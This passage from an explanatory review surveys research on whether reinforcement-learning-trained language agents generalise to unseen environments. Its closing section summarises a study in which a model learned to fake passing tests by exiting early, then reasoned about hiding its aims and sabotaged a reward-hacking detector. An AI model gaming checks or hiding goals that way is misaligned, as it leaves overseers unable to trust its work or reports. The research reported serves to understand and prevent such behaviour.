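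Liu and colleagues call their evidence indicative. They tested one of the two properties directly by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions in half of the training attempts, without changing the task or the rewards. In ALFWorld, the agent might read about a dusty mug near the sink, and in WebShop it saw advertisements for other clothes.

Across both starting versions and three training environments, held-out scores were higher with the added details in 11 of 15 comparisons, and the average gain over all 15 was 2.8 points. After training on WebShop, for example, the SFT-prepared model scored 25.8% on ALFWorld with the details and 17.0% without them. Held-in gains hardly changed. But in 14 of the 15 cases, the held-out score with the details was still lower than before training, so the details mostly made the drop smaller.

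The added details also changed at random, so the experiment increased variety as well as length. Earlier, agents that saw varied states learned to ignore a background colour, and these agents may have learned to ignore irrelevant details in a similar way. Adding the same irrelevant paragraph to every description would test whether length alone helps.

### Preparation and written reasoning

The SFT preparation protected performance in the environments it included. After training on Sokoban, the RL-prepared model's WebShop score fell from 34.4% to 15.0%, while the SFT-prepared model's fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. But the SFT-prepared model lost more of its performance on Sokoban, which the preparation left out. After training on WebShop, its Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the RL-prepared model's barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.8%. Liu and colleagues recommend including as many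 environments as possible in such preparation, though their evidence that leaving one out does harm comes from Sokoban alone.

*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) supports using varied examples in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It compared two models, one fine-tuned on a more diverse dataset than the other, after both had gone through the same reinforcement learning. In environments missing from the SFT data, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 16.9 percentage points higher for the model with the more diverse examples. However, the reinforcement learning included these environments, so they were not new to the agent when it was tested.

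Written reasoning had a larger effect. In the main experiments, the model wrote out its thoughts before each action. When Liu and colleagues turned this off in both training and testing, most held-out scores fell. After training on ALFWorld, the SFT-prepared model succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks with written reasoning and 1.0% without it. Someone looking only at held-in scores would have missed the problem. In Sokoban, the held-in gain was larger without written reasoning (60.7 points, against 35.7 with it), but the same agent did worse in all three other environments.

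Liu and colleagues conclude that writing out the reasoning keeps a model from relying on shortcuts that work only in training. But they don't report how the models performed without written reasoning before training. If the models already did badly in WebShop without it, some of the difference existed before training.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies share two environments, so we can compare them on the same moves.

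| Trained in → tested in | Xi, 3B | Xi, 7B | Liu, RL-prepared | Liu, SFT-prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld → WebShop | 15.3 → 21.9 | 28.6 → 34.3 | 34.4 → 15.2 | 38.3 → 30.5 |
| WebShop → ALFWorld | 13.2 → 23.1 | 26.6 → 24.1 | 25.8 → 10.8 | 21.9 → 17.0 |

The choice of environments therefore can't explain the whole disagreement. A likely reason is that the models started from different points. Xi and colleagues began with general chat models, which could learn skills that apply in any of the environments, such as giving commands in the right form and reacting to replies. Liu and colleagues' models had already practiced some of these skills, so further training could improve them less and damage more of what they had learned.

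This explanation fits what happened when Xi and colleagues trained their agents in a second environment after the first. Scores in unseen environments rose by only about 0.3 points on average, and some fell sharply. For example, training an ALFWorld agent further on WebShop cut its BabyAI score from 72.9 to 49.7.

The RL-prepared model lost 15 points on ALFWorld even though it had never trained there, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. The studies also used different model families and scored WebShop differently. Liu and colleagues listed the valid actions in the prompt at every step in all four environments, while Xi and colleagues did so only in BabyAI. Training the same model from both kinds of starting point would show how much the preparation matters.

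### Larger and newer models

Both studies used small models released in 2024. Tests on newer and much larger models have mostly found gains in environments the models weren't trained in. But each large-model study below trained on a single collection of tasks, so these studies can't show whether training environments that produce larger held-in gains also produce larger held-out gains.

Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, trained GLM 4.6, a 357-billion-parameter model, in a simulated customer-support department. The agent used 23 tools to look up orders, apply company policies and answer customers. After one pass through 1,000 tasks with GRPO, its success rate on new tasks in the same department rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. It also improved on all four outside tests, by 2.0 to 7.4 percentage points, with the largest gain in customer service for a different shop.

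The same company, Surge AI, later trained Qwen3.5-122B on 363 office tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, files and web pages. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* that success on new office tasks rose from 10.0% to 27.5%, and scores on five outside tests rose by 2.8 to 9.6 points. Two of those tests were in programming, which the training tasks didn't include. On one of them, the agent ran a formal test of its code in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5% before training. The agent seems to have learned to check its work, which is useful in both office tasks and programming.

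This model first learned from 3,000 successful attempts by a stronger model, and the study didn't separate the effect of that offline stage from that of reinforcement learning. The reward also included some credit for using tools and finishing normally, which may explain part of the improvement. Second and third passes through the same tasks made performance worse.

The average held-out gain was 5.2 points in the customer-support study and 5.4 in the office study, not much above Xi and colleagues' 3.4, but it was a much larger share of the held-in gain, at 45% and 31% compared with 7–8%. The held-out tests in these two studies were also closer to the training tasks than a household chore is to a web search, since most involved calling software tools. Similarity doesn't guarantee transfer, though, since in *SEAL* (2026) ordinary reinforcement learning on one tool-use test raised small Qwen2.5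 models' averages on others by only about one point.

Surge AI sells training data, and Mehta and colleagues credit the realism of their simulated company for some of the transfer. But they didn't train on a less realistic version for comparison. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) shows that realism isn't essential. Its search agents trained in fictional worlds generated by fixed rules and got better at searching for real information, though agents trained on real Wikipedia pages still did better on questions about Wikipedia. Results from training on Sokoban are also mixed. As *GlyphBench* (2026) notes, Hu and colleagues found in 2025 that training on Sokoban or Tetris improved performance on planning problems and WebShop, whereas Liu and colleagues saw WebShop scores fall after training on Sokoban.

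Agents seem to gain less from training when the new task is further from the old one. In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026), an agent trained on generated problems gained 0.63 on the study's scale when tested on unseen families of optimisation problems. It gained only 0.24 and 0.16 on two groups of problems that required a different kind of decision or limited how much the agent could investigate.

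Predicting how an environment will respond may transfer to new environments better than acting does. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how a computer terminal responds to commands. Its score rose by 14.2 points on terminals. It also rose by 11.8 points in search, 11.5 in software engineering and 5.0 in tool calling, although the model was trained only on terminals. Most of these gains are large compared with those of the acting agents, perhaps because errors and changes of state follow similar patterns in different programs. The model chose no actions, so the result doesn't show that an agent would act better in those environments.

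## Training one agent on very many generated environments

Xi and colleagues found that agents trained in a single text environment usually gained only a few points in others. One remedy is to train one agent in hundreds or thousands of varied environments, so that any new environment mostly recombines parts the agent has practised with. Adding levels helped in this way in Procgen, but the levels of one game share the same rules. The experiments below also vary the goals, the rules or the tools. Their agents did much better on many unfamiliar tasks, but still failed when a task needed something that training rarely or never included.

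### A 3D world with changing goals

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained agents in XLand, a 3D simulation built at DeepMind. Each task combines a world (the terrain and objects), a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. A program builds the goals from simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives its own goal as an input and earns a point for every step on which the goal is met. An episode lasts 900 steps.

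Most tasks picked at random are too easy or too hard to learn much from, so the researchers first had the agent and a player that moved at random each try a proposed task ten times. The task entered training only if the agent seldom scored high, the agent very probably beat the random player, and the random player did badly. The researchers trained several agents side by side, each with its own thresholds for these tests, and replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones. Without this selection of tasks, the score at the 10th percentile of test tasks fell by about 65%.

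The researchers kept two sets of tasks out of training. One had 11,746 generated tasks, made by pairing each of 1,678 combinations of world and game with each of seven other players. The other had 42 tasks written by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the generated test tasks, and the researchers concluded that the rest were impossible. This is a lenient measure, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. A stricter measure compares the agent with an estimate of the best possible play, based on other trained agents. On that measure, the agent scored 112% at the median and 82% at the 10th percentile.

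The hand-written tasks show more about the agent's limits, because some contain situations that the training generator could not produce. In one, the agent has to build a ramp across a chasm to reach an object. The agent walked into the chasm and got stuck, and the training worlds had never contained a place it could not escape. It sometimes built a single ramp successfully, but failed when it needed several. It also failed to lead another player, which was programmed to follow it, onto a particular floor.

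The researchers trained the agent on individual hand-written tasks for another 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes. Its average score on the selected tasks rose from 39% to 77% of the 900-point maximum, and it learned an easy version of the task with the follower. An agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps reached only 9%. Broad training had therefore prepared the agent to learn tasks it could not yet do well.

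### Rules the agent has to discover

DeepMind designed its next agent, AdA, to do this learning during the test itself, without changing its network's weights. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, describes AdA's training in a new version of XLand that has rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they touch and leave a purple cube. Some of these rules can be hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several trials at the same task and remembers earlier ones, like the agent that tries the other door after a failure.

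The team generated a pool of 25 billion tasks by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. As in the earlier work, a program chose tasks of suitable difficulty. The most successful version kept an archive of tasks on which the agent seemed to have the most room to improve. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, and each trial lasted at least 75 steps, so it played at most about 1.3 billion trials, enough to cover only about 5% of the pool even if it never repeated a task.

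The team tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks and 30 hand-written single-player tasks, none of which appeared in its training. With more trials, its score improved on over 80% of the generated tasks. On the hand-written tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players, although the players complained of a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores.

Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks also did better on test tasks than agents of the same size trained on 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger of two network sizes. Each pool had its own mix of worlds and games, so we can't tell whether the worlds or the games mattered more.

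One task that people could solve and AdA could not is called Spacer Tool. The player has to use one object to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand. A simple calculation shows why such gaps can survive in a large training set. If a situation occurs in a fraction f of environments, the probability that n randomly chosen environments all lack it is

$$(1-f)^n$$

If a situation occurs in 1% of environments, the probability that it appears in none of the training environments is 90% with 10 environments, 37% with 100 and 0.7% with 500. If it occurs in 0.01%, the probability is still 82% with 2,000 environments. The first few hundred environments therefore include most of the common situations, but rare ones may stay missing until many more are added. Even when a rare situation occurs in training, the agent may encounter it too seldom to learn from it.

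### DeepSeek's 1,827 synthetic environments

Language-model developers now generate environments too, each usually a database with software tools for reading or changing it. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave one of the clearest accounts of this in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its technical report on a model released that December.

DeepSeek used an AI agent to build the environments. Given a category such as travel planning, the agent collected data from the internet, stored it in a database and wrote tools for looking things up, such as one that lists the hotels in a city. It then wrote a simple task, a program that solves the task and another that checks the answer. The solving program could get data only through the tools, so a model using the same tools could also solve the task. If the check rejected the solution, the agent revised the solving program or the checking program. Finally, it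 made the task harder step by step, adding tools when necessary.

One resulting task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou in which no city, hotel, restaurant or attraction appears twice. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two meals together must cost less than 350 yuan, and other limits apply for cheaper hotels. Finding a plan that meets all these conditions takes a long search, but a program can easily check a finished plan.

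DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks, or about 2.4 tasks each. The report's introduction also mentions 85,000 prompts, but most of them are for other kinds of training, including 50,275 search tasks and 24,667 programming tasks. Tasks in the synthetic environments make up about 5% of the total.

To test whether training on the synthetic tasks improved performance on other tasks, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a supervised fine-tuned model, using only the synthetic tasks. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks that were not part of training. One was τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. The other two, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, test models on software connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard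 for giving language models tools. An earlier DeepSeek model, whose reinforcement learning covered only search and programming, did not improve on these benchmarks.

The result fits an argument in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), which separates adding tasks from adding environments. Training on many tasks in one environment E₀ improves the agent's expected return there, V(E₀). Training across environments improves an average:

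$$J = \mathbb{E}_{E \sim p(E)}\big[V(E)\big]$$

Here p(E) is the probability that the generator produces environment E. DeepSeek's search agent had over 11 times as many tasks as the synthetic environments provided, but all the search tasks involved the same kind of work with the same kind of tool. J averages only over environments the generator can produce, so a high J does not guarantee good results in other environments, as the XLand agent's fall into the chasm shows.

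DeepSeek's comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from the number of environments or from their similarity to the test tasks. A synthetic travel agency resembles τ²-Bench's airline more than a programming task does, because both require the agent to follow a customer's conditions and look up records with special tools. A few dozen such environments might have worked nearly as well, but researchers would have to vary the number to find out.

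### From ten environments to two thousand

In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on generated environments. AI agents used data from the web to build 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools. The model first learned from recorded solutions and was then trained with GRPO. *Agent-World* used parts of three tool-use benchmarks to compare versions trained on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and all 1,978 environments.

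The average score on four kinds of task rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them. It improved most between 10 and 500 environments and more slowly after that, as expected from the calculation about rare situations. However, the scores with no environments match those of the original Qwen3 model, so some of the 20-point gain may come from learning to use tools at all. About half of the gain comes from web search, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%.

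The researchers also compared their finished model with one trained in environments from an earlier project, *EnvScaler* (2026). The table shows average scores, in percent, on the full benchmarks. BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly.

| Benchmark | Original Qwen3-8B | EnvScaler-8B | Agent-World-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Mark | 2.4 | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| BFCL V4 | 40.4 | 47.6 | 51.4 |
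| τ²-Bench | 26.2 | 37.9 | 54.6 |

The paper gives 61.8% for its own model on τ²-Bench, but the three category scores average 54.6%. Both kinds of training improved results on all three benchmarks, though even the better model failed more than 90% of MCP-Mark tasks. Outside tool use, the EnvScaler model did worse than the original Qwen3 on two programming benchmarks, while the Agent-World model did better on both. Training in many environments can thus damage skills that aren't practiced in those environments.

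Some of the Agent-World environments came from descriptions of real MCP servers, the same type of software that MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe use. This makes the training realistic but also more similar to those two tests, so the programming results are better evidence of broad transfer.

*EnvFactory* (2026) also reports diminishing returns, with only 85 environments and 2,575 tasks. Scores on unseen tool-use tasks rose more between 50 and 75 environments than between 75 and 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller gain from the second even if every environment were equally useful.

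Variety can help even with very few environments. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds, such as working out a program's output or its input. A Llama model trained on the four kinds did better on mathematics, which neither set included, than one trained on the contest problems. The synthetic problems also differed from the real ones in source and style, so variety may not fully explain the difference.

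Choosing environments that target the agent's weaknesses may be more efficient than adding more. Dong and colleagues tested a larger, 14-billion-parameter model on newly generated tasks, had an AI agent analyse its failures, and generated more training tasks of the kinds it had failed. Two rounds of this raised its score on MCP-Mark's database tasks from 29.5% to 38.1%. They did not compare this with the same amount of extra training on untargeted tasks, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the targeting.

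*EnvHarness* (2026) made the comparison with equal numbers of environments, but without reinforcement learning. The model's weights stayed fixed, and it could look up written lessons drawn from earlier attempts in each set of environments. On a benchmark of real software problems, the model did better with lessons from targeted environments than with lessons from existing benchmark environments (52.1%) or from untargeted generated ones (50.4%).

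### Training that resembles the test

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models did far better on benchmarks than their economic effect would suggest (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). A model might pass a hard programming test, but then introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, and bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

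Sutskever suggested as an explanation that the company teams who keep producing new training environments take ideas from the benchmarks, perhaps without intending to, because they want the next model to score well on release. If the models also generalise poorly, their scores will rise much faster than their usefulness. Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought models were like the first.

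If this is right, a benchmark can be new to a model in every detail and still be an in-distribution test, because the developers built the training environments to resemble it. But Sutskever offered this only as a possible explanation, based partly on what he had heard about other companies, and had no measurements of how much it inflates scores. Patel suggested that developers could widen the range of environments to cover good judgement as well as contest problems, but also wondered whether finding a way of learning that carries over from one environment to others would be better.

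One way to check is to test models on work that nobody designed as a benchmark. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on jobs that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to people. In October 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models the following month. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of benchmark results.

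There is a gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work, but its cause is less clear. Hong and colleagues say that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark. They add that benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and often compare models with older models rather than with people. Epoch's tasks also require a model to find the background information itself, which would make them hard even for a model that had never trained on anything like a benchmark.

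Recent results on unfamiliar games count against the strongest version of Sutskever's doubt. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to work out by trying things, as AdA did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9%. In the announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels and had become better at exploring unfamiliar environments. Developers can also build practice games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, but a model that works out new rules this efficiently has learned more than the answers to problems it has already seen.

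### Cheating that spread beyond programming

In generated environments, software often writes the checks that decide the reward. This creates another risk, reward hacking, in which an agent can exploit a flaw in a check to earn the reward without doing the task. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines what else a model learns when this happens.

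Researchers taught a pretrained model several ways to cheat, either by training it on invented documents that described them or by putting instructions in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such cheating. One method was to exit the program early with the code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to pass. As expected, the model learned to cheat.

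At about the same time, it began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks, although the training had not directly rewarded any of this behavior. When the researchers asked simple questions about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear well-intentioned while hiding other aims. It also cooperated with fictional criminals, and when the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

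The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, in which it learned from ratings of its replies in conversations. It behaved well in tests that resembled those conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent with tools. Its good behaviour in the safety-training environment therefore poorly predicted its behaviour in another one, just as the CoinRun agents' high scores on training levels poorly predicted their scores on new levels.

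Three measures helped: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied by including tasks like those in which the model had misbehaved, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the third measure, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, the model still cheated in over 99% of cases, but its misbehaviour in other tests fell by 75–90%. This is probably because text on the internet links cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that learns to cheat against instructions also becomes more likely to act badly in other ways. When cheating is allowed, it no longer suggests bad intentions.

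The researchers chose environments that were easy to cheat in and told the model how to cheat, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary training has such effects. But they show that a model can carry an unwanted habit into settings very different from the one where it learned the habit. The rise in harmful answers after Ren and colleagues' mathematics training may be a similar case. A developer who adds a thousand environments to improve a model's skills therefore also has to check what else the environments' rewards encourage. The developer can't see this in the programming score, because a successful cheat and an honest solution earn the same reward.
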